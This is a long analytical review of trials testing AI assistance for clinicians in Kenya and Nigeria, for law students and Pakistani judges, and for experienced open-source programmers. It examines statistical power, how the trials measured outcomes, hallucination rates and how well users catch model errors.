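Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the term in brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0148 = 0.0344. Multiplying this by 7.85 gives 0.270, and dividing that by 0.005² (0.000025) gives about 10,800 patients per arm.

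| Failure rate falls from 2.0% to | Patients per arm, ignoring clustering | Patients per arm with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

The number rises so fast because the difference between the rates is squared. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients.

Agweyu and colleagues planned for the fall from 2% to 1% in the first row, and analysed about 4,700 patients per arm. If the tool had reduced failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial of that size would have had about a 45% chance of a significant result, or about one in three after allowing for clustering. The control group's failure rate was exactly the 2% in their plan, although they say that failures were rarer than they had expected. The more important problem was that they had planned for a very large effect.

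### "No effect" and "no effect shown"

The trial didn't show that the tool had an effect, but it also didn't show that there was none. Its interval includes a reduction of almost half in the odds of failure, no change, and a slight increase. To show that the tool has no effect, or one too small to matter, the whole interval would have to lie among differences that clinicians consider unimportant. The trial does count against an effect as large as the one it was designed to find, since the interval for the odds ratio just excludes a halving.

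The researchers interpret the result in much the same way. They estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, and conclude that large benefits are unlikely but small ones remain possible. They are less careful in their abstract, where they write that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure".

Agweyu and colleagues also call the tool safe in their abstract, but they acknowledge in their discussion that the trial was too small to rule out an increase in serious harm. Fourteen patients with the tool died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 without it, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. With so few events, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the results are compatible with the tool nearly doubling the odds of serious harm.

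The researchers give several reasons why a real benefit might not have appeared. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so there was less to improve than at many other clinics. Fourteen days may be too short to see some benefits. Officers were also free to ignore the tool, which the researchers defend as a realistic test of ordinary use. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, calls the results "reassuring but also sobering" in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). He told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The team decided not to extend the trial.

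### Measuring care instead of patients

In medicine, a process measure records what clinicians do, such as whether they order the right test, and an outcome measure records what happens to the patient. The case for process measures is strongest when bad outcomes are rare. Lilford, Chilton and colleagues, in *Evaluating policy and service interventions*, point out that a change in outcomes cannot be larger than the change in errors that produced it, and is usually much smaller because patients also do badly for other reasons. In their example, a study of outcomes needs about four times as many patients as a study of process even when every bad outcome results from an error. When errors cause a quarter of the bad outcomes, the outcome study needs more than 200 times as many.

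The same reasoning applied to Penda's figures shows how hard it was for the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures. Suppose that every failure came from a treatment error, that all errors were equally dangerous, and that the tool prevented 13% of them, as in the first study. Failures would then fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%, and detecting this would take about 46,000 patients per arm, even without allowing for clustering. Detecting the fall in treatment errors would take only about 750 visits per arm. The fall in failures could be larger if the tool mainly prevented the most dangerous errors, which is the purpose of red alerts. But many failures must have causes that no clinician controls, which would make the fall smaller. The researchers couldn't have planned around these numbers, because the first study's results came out only after the trial had started.

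Lilford and colleagues, however, accept a process measure as a substitute for an outcome only if the link between them is established, and here the link is unclear. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of Penda's visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered the phone said they felt better. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, notes that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up by themselves. A better treatment plan may change very little for these patients.

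Some errors matter but take longer than 14 days to cause harm. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she would have sent him home, his cold would probably have cleared up, and a phone call two weeks later could have recorded a successful treatment.

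Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading guide to the quality of care. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicines they thought they needed. If a tool led officers to withhold unnecessary antibiotics, more patients might therefore return for another consultation, and the trial could have counted some of those visits as failures.

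The best process measures for a tool like this are probably specific actions whose effects other research has measured. *Why Economic Analysis of Health System Improvement Interventions Matters* recommends measuring such actions and then using a model to estimate how many patients benefit. For example, a study could count how many people with high blood pressure start treatment, and use earlier drug trials to estimate the number of strokes prevented. The trial recorded how many patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment, but the numbers, 23 of 132 with the tool and 36 of 153 without it, were too small to show whether the tool made a difference. An "appropriate treatment plan" provides more data because the panel can rate one for every visit, but nobody has established how much patients benefit when that rating improves.

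## A second opinion for health workers in Nigeria, judged in four ways

The Kenyan trial did not settle whether AI Consult had helped patients too little for the trial to detect or had improved the records more than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar tool in Nigeria with a design that can help separate these possibilities. A physician examined and treated every patient, and then judged what a health worker planned to do with and without a language model's advice. The researchers also judged the same plans in three other ways, and the four methods gave different results.

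The study ran from January to May 2025 at two private clinics in the city of Kano. The users were community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma in outreach and basic care. They are sometimes the main providers of care in understaffed public clinics.

### What happened at each visit

A health worker saw the patient first and wrote a note with the symptoms, findings, diagnosis and plan. The plan could be conditional, such as a malaria drug to be given only after a positive test. The software sent this note to a language model, which replied with advice, and the worker could then revise the plan. The result was two plans by the same person for the same patient. The model was o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024, as Abaluck and colleagues (2026) record in the trial's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*

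The researchers had instructed the model to answer like a senior physician, with two or three short actions, and to suggest only tests that the clinics could run. In one example, a worker has prescribed naproxen to a patient with a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The model advises the worker to measure the blood pressure again, inspect the joint, and reconsider the naproxen because it can raise blood pressure.

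The patient then saw a physician, gave their full history again, and received the physician's treatment instead of either of the worker's plans. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered one. That evening or the next day, the physician read the results, updated their own plan and rated the worker's two plans, which were labelled only A and B.

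The study covered 660 visits and 21 health workers. For the first few weeks, a software error always showed physicians the unassisted plan first. Physicians judged the first plan they read somewhat more harshly, so those ratings would have favoured the model. Abaluck and colleagues therefore used only the 491 later visits for measures based on physicians' opinions, and all 660 for the other measures.

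### Four verdicts on the same plans

The health workers liked the advice. They changed prescriptions in 54% of visits, diagnoses in 41% and tests in 33%, and after 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. They reported a medical error in only 0.5% of visits, yet 10 of the 18 who answered a final survey agreed that the advice had contained errors. Workers had to write a description of any error they reported, which may have discouraged them from reporting errors.

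The other judges were less enthusiastic, except for the academic physicians who read the notes:

| Judged by | Measure | Unassisted plans | Change with the model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, 59 selected visits | Treatment contains an error | 63% | −15.8 points |
| On-site physicians, the same 59 visits | Treatment contains an error | 93% | −3.6 points, not significant |
| On-site physicians, 450 rated visits | Treatment contains an error | 64% | −0.9 points, not significant |
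| Likeness to the physician's plan | Omits something the physician prescribed | 66% | −1.4 points, borderline |
| Likeness to the physician's plan | Adds something the physician didn't prescribe | 81% | −1.1 points, not significant |
| Laboratory tests | Malaria test for a patient without malaria | 52% | −3.8 points |
| Laboratory tests | Urine test for a patient without an infection | 7% | +3.7 points |
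| Laboratory tests | Anaemia test for a patient without anaemia | 8% | +5.1 points |
| Laboratory tests | Wrong treatment for one of the three conditions | 7% | −0.4 points, not significant |

On-site physicians found errors in most of the unassisted plans, so there was plenty of room to improve. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2. This result is more informative than the Kenyan trial's because it rules out a large effect on this measure. A 13% fall in errors, like the fall in treatment errors in Penda's first study, would have been a drop of about 8 points here.

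The measure is coarse, however, because a plan with three errors still counts as faulty after the worker fixes two. More detailed questions did show small gains. The share of plans lacking a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share lacking needed care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. Diagnoses did not improve, and the number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

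Physicians also estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose by following the worker's plan instead of the physician's. The researchers gave them a scale with reference errors, such as about five hours lost for giving a child an unnecessary antibiotic and 11 weeks for failing to treat a child's malaria. By these estimates, the advice saved about six days of healthy life per patient, with a margin of error of about 29 days either way. A few very dangerous errors can largely determine such an average, so it is nearly as hard to measure as a rare patient outcome.

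To compare the workers' plans directly with the physician's, the researchers grouped equivalent drugs and diagnoses, so that a syrup and a pill of the same medicine counted as a match. The assisted plans were hardly any closer to the physician's than the unassisted ones. With assistance, workers prescribed slightly more drugs that the physician hadn't chosen.

The laboratory results were mixed. The advice led workers to drop some needless malaria tests, which is a real saving, although in the later 491 visits the reduction was only 1.4 points and not significant. It also led them to order 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests, and each set found one case. Abaluck and colleagues think the anaemia result suggests poor diagnostic accuracy, since 11% of all screened adults had anaemia. But the extra tests produced only 24 known results, and testing 24 randomly chosen patients would find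 one case or none about a quarter of the time. The results therefore don't show that the model was worse than chance at choosing whom to test, though it may have been no better.

One worker also misunderstood the model's advice and dropped a malaria test that would have been positive. The advice was to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test from the plan but left the malaria drug in, so the patient would still have received the drug, but without a test to confirm the disease.

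### Why readers of the notes saw more improvement

The academic physicians worked at a university and a teaching hospital in Kano and had four years of postgraduate training. Two of them reviewed each of 59 visits. The researchers had picked these visits because the on-site physician had either rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or seen a large difference between the two plans. Results from such a sample don't apply to ordinary visits, but they can show whether two kinds of judge agree about the same patients.

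The academics and the on-site physicians clearly disagreed on some questions. The academics picked the assisted plan as less harmful 25 percentage points more often than the unassisted plan, while the on-site physicians picked it 7 points less often. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers' choice of visits should also have tilted the on-site ratings towards the assisted plans, because an unassisted plan that a physician had marked too harshly was more likely to get into the sample. However, the two groups nearly agreed on long-term harm. The academics found a fall of 8.4 points and the on-site physicians a fall of 6.5, though the second figure was not significant.

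A manual check of the cases found that most of the disagreement was over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted workers to address it, and the academics gave more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The researchers had instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart trouble, so the on-site physicians were probably closer to the clinics' view of what mattered at such a visit.

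Either group could be right. The academics may have known more about the long-term risk of strokes and heart disease. The on-site physicians had met the patients, and may have doubted that someone who came in with a sore leg would keep taking pills for a condition they couldn't feel. None of the study's measures can show which group was right, because nobody followed the patients for years.

Retrospective review also has a more general weakness, which is that the reviewer judges a record written by the clinician under review. That record can be consistent and still omit the fact that matters. Suppose a woman comes in with a cough and has also been exhausted for two months. If the health worker never asks about tiredness, the note will list a cough, a chest infection and a suitable medicine, and the reviewer will find nothing wrong. A physician who talks to her finds out that she is exhausted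 and tests her for anaemia.

A language model that reads the same note as the reviewer also lacks any information the note leaves out. It can correct a dose, fill in a missing instruction or point out that a diagnosis doesn't fit the recorded symptoms. These are the same improvements a reviewer can see. Such a tool may therefore do better in a review of records than with patients, even if the reviewers are careful and don't know which notes had its help.

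This argument explains only part of the disagreement in Kano. The academics also had the on-site physician's note and all the test results, so they knew much of what the worker had missed. Assessments made without examining the patient don't always favour the tool, either. When the researchers had GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, assess the harm from all 450 pairs of plans, it found no significant improvement, and neither had the on-site physicians. The study shows that judges with different training and contact with the patient can disagree about whether a tool helps, but it doesn't show that the academics were misled.

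Agweyu and colleagues faced another difficulty when they reviewed records from AI Consult's earlier version. Reviewers found safety concerns in 14% of the notes they rated high quality and 63% of those they rated totally inadequate. Careless clinicians may write worse notes and provide worse care, but the same pattern would appear if reviewers favoured fuller notes, as they may have done in Penda's first study.

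Most evidence about AI tools for health workers comes from people rating written answers. Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, compared answers that Nigerian health workers wrote with and without ChatGPT. According to CHW Central's summary (2025), clinicians and patients rated the 36 participants' assisted answers as more accurate, complete and empathetic. In a Rwandan study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, experts received $9.17 for each assessment of a model's answers. The researchers consider expert review too expensive for routine checks at national scale and say field studies must confirm their promising results.

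### Why so many changes achieved so little

The model recommended about 3.75 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort these recommendations by whether they would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's and whether the worker had followed them.

| Recommendations about | Closer to the physician | Further away | Followed, if closer | Followed, if further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
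| Prescriptions | 50% | 44% | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 40% | 53% | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 57% | 25% | 34% | 11% |
| All, including history and examination | 53% | 35% | 37% | 34% |

For tests and prescriptions together, the model was about as likely to lead the health worker away from the physician's choice as towards it.

The workers' plans barely moved closer to the physician's because the net improvement was small compared with the initial disagreement. Per 100 patients, workers made about 25 prescription changes that brought them closer to the physician and 15 that took them further away, a net gain of 10. Before the advice, the same 100 patients had about 274 prescription mismatches, counting drugs that only the worker chose and drugs that only the physician chose. Workers could therefore revise more than half of their prescriptions and remain about as far from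 the physician as before.

The workers' notes might have been at fault, since they were the model's only information about the patients. To test this, the researchers ran the model again on artificial notes that combined the physician's account of the symptoms and findings with the worker's diagnosis and plan. Test recommendations that agreed with the physician rose from 37 to about 47 per 100 patients, and those that disagreed fell from 49 to about 42. Prescription recommendations didn't change significantly. Across all categories, the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

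So better questioning of patients would have solved only a small part of the problem, at least with this model. But physicians also leave things out of their notes, so the artificial notes may still have lacked facts the physician had used. Abaluck and colleagues can't tell whether the remaining gap came from missing facts or from the model's reading of the facts it had.

### Can the person using the tool filter out bad advice?

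Developers often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. The researchers had trained the workers to treat the model's advice as possibly wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with. Overall, the workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have moved them closer to the physician and 34% of those that would have moved them further away, so they were hardly more likely to follow good advice than bad.

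With prescriptions, and even more with advice to the patient, the health workers were clearly more willing to follow recommendations that agreed with the physician than ones that didn't. With tests, they hardly distinguished between the two, and much of the misguided advice was about tests. An unnecessary test may seem harmless to someone who isn't sure, especially in a study where nobody will carry it out.

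In the Kenyan review, Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the model's harmful advice but only 22% of its beneficial advice. Some of this difference is probably due to inertia rather than a preference for bad advice. A later audit found that in most of the cases reviewers had flagged as major safety concerns, the model had failed to object to something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician "follows" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan.

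Experiments with planted errors are a cleaner test, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians were given recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and only half of the cases contained an error. The effect on someone who read a wrong recommendation was therefore presumably much larger. The trial had no group without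 AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

Expertise only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

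When a tool is meant to make up for a lack of training, its users may not be able to catch its mistakes. A health worker needs a second opinion because they lack a physician's knowledge, but they would need much of that knowledge to tell when the second opinion is wrong. Human oversight can still work where a mistake is easy to check, such as a dose that contradicts a printed guideline. It is a weak safeguard when catching the mistake takes more medical knowledge than the task normally requires.

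### What the design can't settle

The workers knew that nobody would act on their plans, which is one of the caveats Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) list in a presentation of the early results. No patient was pressing for antibiotics, and the workers had no reason to sell drugs for the clinic. The study therefore probably recorded less overtreatment than occurs in normal practice, which left the model fewer mistakes to correct.

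Comparing two plans for the same patient removes differences between patients and between workers, so 491 visits were enough for a fairly precise estimate. But each worker saw between 25 and 40 patients and read the model's advice on all of them. If workers learned from it, their later unassisted plans would have improved too, and the comparison would have understated the benefit. The Kenyan trial avoided this by keeping each clinician in one group throughout. In Nigeria, the assisted plan also always came from a second look at the case, which biases the comparison in the model's favour. Nobody knows which bias was larger.

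The on-site physician is also an imperfect standard. The researchers wrote in their analysis plan (2025), before the study began, that these physicians have the best information about the patient but may make errors. The academics found serious errors by the physician in only two of the 59 visits. But physicians ordered an anaemia test for only 4 of the 49 patients whose laboratory results showed anaemia, the same number as the unassisted health workers did. A plan better than the physician's would therefore have counted as a worse match.

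This affects the measure of likeness most. When physicians rated the plans, they had already seen the extra test results and updated their own plan. Their ratings could still have been biased if they recognised the model's work, and when they guessed which plan was assisted, they were right 58% of the time. But they tended to favour the plan they believed was assisted, so prejudice against AI doesn't explain the weak result. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed it.

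The study is a narrow basis for wider conclusions. It covered two clinics under one owner during the dry season, when malaria is rare, and the workers were better trained than most in their profession. They said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, so many of the cases were beyond their usual work. In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such tools are "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. That is reasonable for o1-mini with a single round of written advice, but the study is too small to support it for language models in general. A stronger model would probably give better advice about prescriptions, where the physician's account of the symptoms made no difference, but it would still depend on the health worker to ask the patient the right questions.

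## Legal work done with and without AI

Lawyers mostly produce documents, which researchers can grade directly, without the follow-up calls they made two weeks later in Kenya. Most trials of legal AI have still used students and invented files, presumably because lawyers' time is expensive and clients' papers are confidential.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Law students did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, and the graders didn't know which students had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

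### Six assignments and two tools

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested two newer kinds of tool. One was o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, a commercial legal assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches a database of legal sources and gives the model the passages it finds along with the user's question. Vincent ran on GPT-4o, according to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024). Because the tools differed in both model and retrieval, the trial can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of retrieval.

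The participants were 127 second- and third-year students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) reports that the researchers developed the six tasks with working lawyers. The tasks included an email to a client, a legal memo, a contract and an analysis of a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Each student did two tasks with each of the two AI tools and two without AI. The researchers rotated the conditions across three groups, so about 42 students did each task in each condition.

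Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and the overall quality score was the average of the five. Students reported their own times. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives the main results from the 2025 working paper. The journal version, published in 2026, revised some figures.

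| Compared with no AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, on four of the six tasks | 10–28% higher | 8–15% higher |
| Time, on five tasks | 12–28% less | 14–37% less |
| Quality per minute, on five tasks | 34–140% higher | 38–115% higher |
| Hallucinations in the submitted work | 11 | 3, about the same as without AI |

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a court case that never happened.

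Most of the improvement in quality was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. With o1-preview, the analysis also improved on three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and the one clear gain came when students used o1-preview to analyse a complaint that the researchers had supplied. Testing two tools on six tasks gave twelve chances to find such a gain, so this one could easily be luck. Neither tool improved the quality of the contract, a non-disclosure agreement.

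The productivity figures look too large. If students with o1-preview had produced work that was 28% better in 28% less time, the best result on each measure, quality per minute would have risen by 78% (1.28 ÷ 0.72 = 1.78). The reported maximum is 140%, probably because the researchers calculated quality per minute for each student before averaging, which gives a lot of weight to anyone who finished quickly. Suppose two students both score 4, one in 100 minutes and the other in 20. Their separate figures are 0.04 and 0.20, which average 0.12, but together they earned 8 points in 120 minutes, or 0.067 per minute. The measure also rewards haste. A memo that earns the lowest possible score of 1 after five minutes counts as twice as productive as one that earns a 6 after an hour. Looking at quality and time separately is safer.

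The difference in hallucinations, 11 with one tool and 3 with the other, is also less certain than it looks. Students used each tool on about 254 assignments. If the tools were equally prone to hallucination, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Several hallucinations may also have come from one student's memo, which would further weaken the evidence.

The researchers registered the trial in December 2024, six weeks after it ended, so the registration can't show that they chose their measures before they had the data.

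### Errors in commercial research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial legal research tools without users. They put 202 questions to the tools between March and May 2024 and checked the answers by hand. All three tools used retrieval, which their makers had promoted as a remedy for hallucination. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

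The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave correct information without a citation.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
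| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% | About 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the third column, but mainly because it often gave no usable answer. It could search only its publisher's practice guides, while the other two tools could search court decisions and statutes.

Many of the hallucinations involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court decided. It also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI described one decision as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. LexisNexis could truthfully say that such citations link to real documents, but a lawyer would have to read the case to find the mistake.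 An invented case is easier to catch because a search for it finds nothing.

A fourth person, who hadn't seen the original labels, graded 48 of the answers again and matched the labels 85% of the time (a kappa of 0.77), so the definitions seem workable. The error rates are harder to apply, partly because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, including 70 on points where the law differs between courts or has recently changed and 22 that contained a false assumption. They say their figures don't estimate how often the tools fail on everyday questions. LexisNexis also released a new version of its product soon after the test, and today's models are much stronger than those of early 2024.

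### How often a lawyer catches the error

A wrong answer harms a client only if the lawyer relies on it. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI tool 20 questions during a case and one answer in six is wrong, or a little over three errors. A lawyer who catches 90% of the errors will let through about one every three cases, while one who catches 99% will let through about one every thirty cases. A firm might reasonably accept the second result but not the first, even though the tool is the same.

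Magesh and colleagues measured errors before anyone could catch them, while Schwarcz and colleagues counted the errors that remained in finished work. Hallucinations appeared in at most about 1% of the assignments that students did with Vincent, and the retrieval tools that Magesh and colleagues tested hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. This difference doesn't show that the students caught nearly every error, because Magesh and colleagues didn't test Vincent, and its error rate on these six tasks is unknown. The students may also have received wrong answers and not used them. And the two teams may have counted different things, since a professor who grades a memo might notice an invented case but not check whether every real one supports the point.

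Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that only evaluations with people can show whether a tool is helpful. They note that a citation to an overruled case, which they counted as a hallucination, might still give a lawyer a useful place to start.

A trial with planted errors, like the one with Pakistani physicians, could measure how often lawyers catch them. It would need to include subtle errors as well as invented cases, because lawyers probably catch the two at very different rates.

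### Judges using AI in real cases

Trials with practising lawyers are hard to find, and new work still relies on students. Chen and Bao (2026, *Training for Technology*) randomised 164 students to test whether training makes AI more useful in a legal exam. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes another student experiment, on whether AI improves or erodes legal reasoning. Stanford University (2026) has announced a grant to test, in real courts, redesigned procedures and tools for people without a lawyer. One randomised trial is already under way.

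*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the year's strongest trial, which randomised 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The researchers built JudgeGPT, an assistant that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a searchable collection of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. Of the judges, 1,197 received the tool and a course on using it, 180 received the tool and a general course on technology and law, and 182 received only the general course. Those given JudgeGPT then used it in their ordinary work.

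Access to JudgeGPT alone achieved little. Judges who took the specific course sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 from those who took the general one. The specific course also led judges to make more requests to summarise or improve a text and fewer open-ended legal queries, where hallucination is more likely and checking takes longer. Even so, in about a fifth of all prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to do something close to their own job, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little guidance.

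The headline result, that courts resolved more cases, rests on a weaker comparison than the one between the randomised groups. The court records give totals for whole districts and stop at the end of 2024, before the control group had started its course. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared districts by the share of judges who had received the tool and the specific course in March 2024. They estimate that a district with the median share, about 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases in a year than it would have if none of its judges had received them, a rise of 6.3%.

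That is a surprisingly large effect. For a fifth of the judges to raise a district's total by 6.3% on their own, each would have to resolve nearly a third more cases, or about 36 a month on top of the average judge's 115. Yet judges who took the specific course sent only about 22 prompts a month, so each prompt would have had to produce more than one additional decision. The course itself may have made judges more efficient, or they may have passed on what they learned to colleagues. The districts may also have differed in some other way, since judges volunteered for the programme and districts with many volunteers might have been speeding up anyway. The researchers found little sign of this in earlier years, but they have only one year of data from after the course.

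The researchers found no sign that faster work was worse. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%. This is only partly reassuring, because a mistake leads to an appeal only if a litigant notices it and can afford to appeal. How often higher courts overturn the decisions would be a better measure, but those figures will take years to arrive. The researchers also used a language model to compare opinions that each judge had written before and after the courses. It rated the later opinion better 59% of the time for judges with the tool and the specific course, and 42% of the time for the control group. The model's choices matched those of two Pakistani lawyers about as often as the lawyers' choices matched each other (71% and 73%). However, the judges submitted these opinions as part of their course, so they may have picked ones they were proud of.

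None of these measures counts false citations in the judges' opinions. The trial had real users and real cases, but it also does not show how often a professional catches the tool's mistakes.

### Students in place of lawyers

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, ran the same experiment with 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools. They varied how much sympathy the case invited and which outcome the law supported. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy but not with the law, and the students' decisions showed the opposite pattern. Testing only students would have led to the wrong conclusion about judges, and adjusting for the students' inexperience would not have corrected it. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, review the wider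 research and argue that only fairly realistic experiments, above all those with real judges, are likely to apply to real courts.

The student trials still have some value for predicting how lawyers would work with AI. Deciding a case leaves more room for sympathy than drafting a memo does. AI would probably also improve the speed and form of lawyers' work, because the model writes the same clear paragraphs for a law firm partner as for a student. The gains may well be smaller for the partner, who already writes clearly and would start a non-disclosure agreement from the firm's template. In the medical trials, students gained far more from a model than physicians did.

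How students check AI output in an experiment is less likely to carry over to legal practice. A lawyer who works without AI finds cases by reading them, so much of the checking happens during the research. With AI, a lawyer can have a memo before anyone has read the cases it cites, and reading them becomes a separate task that a hurried person can skip. A student in an experiment risks very little by skipping it, but a lawyer has professional duties of competence and supervision. Magesh and colleagues mention a New York lawyer whom a court punished for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

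Lawyers might therefore check more than students do, which would mean fewer errors but less time saved. If AI cuts a 100-minute memo to 75 minutes, and the lawyer then spends five minutes checking each of five cases, no time is saved. But lawyers are busier than volunteers in a trial, and the court cases over invented citations show that some of them don't check at all. The student results can't show which tendency is stronger.

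Set tasks also leave out the client's file. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, the assignment told students what the problem was and supplied the facts. In practice, a lawyer may have thousands of pages to search, and the client may have forgotten to mention the most important one. A tool might help much less when somebody first has to work out which documents to give it. On the other hand, a lawyer who has worked on a case for a year may see at once that a fluent paragraph from the tool contradicts something the client said months earlier, which a student with only a two-page summary could not do.

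A law firm could test some of this without putting clients at risk. It could give its lawyers closed cases they once handled, with the complete files and a research tool that makes known errors. It could then record how long they spent checking the tool's output and which errors they missed. One limitation is that the lawyers would know no court would read their work.

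## Experienced programmers working with AI tools

Programmers in a trial can fix real faults in real products, so their work has practical consequences, unlike a lawyer's work on a closed case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran such a trial in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have changed so much since then that the result is now out of date. When METR tried to update it, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

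### The 2025 trial

The 16 participants developed open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, submitted the finished code for the project's usual review, and reported how long the task took, including any changes the reviewer asked for. The 246 tasks took about two hours each.

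The developers had to list the tasks before the coin flip because AI can change how much people appear to produce. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, and found increases of 14% to 51% with AI. But an assistant may write longer code that does the same job, and a developer may split one change into three. With the tasks settled in advance, the researchers could measure time instead:

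Change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The raw averages gave an increase of 34%. By chance, however, the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The researchers therefore fitted this equation:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient β measures the difference in time with and without AI among tasks with similar forecasts. Converted to a percentage, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

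Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. So for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it, later thought they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. Experts in economics and machine learning forecast larger cuts, of 39% and 38%.

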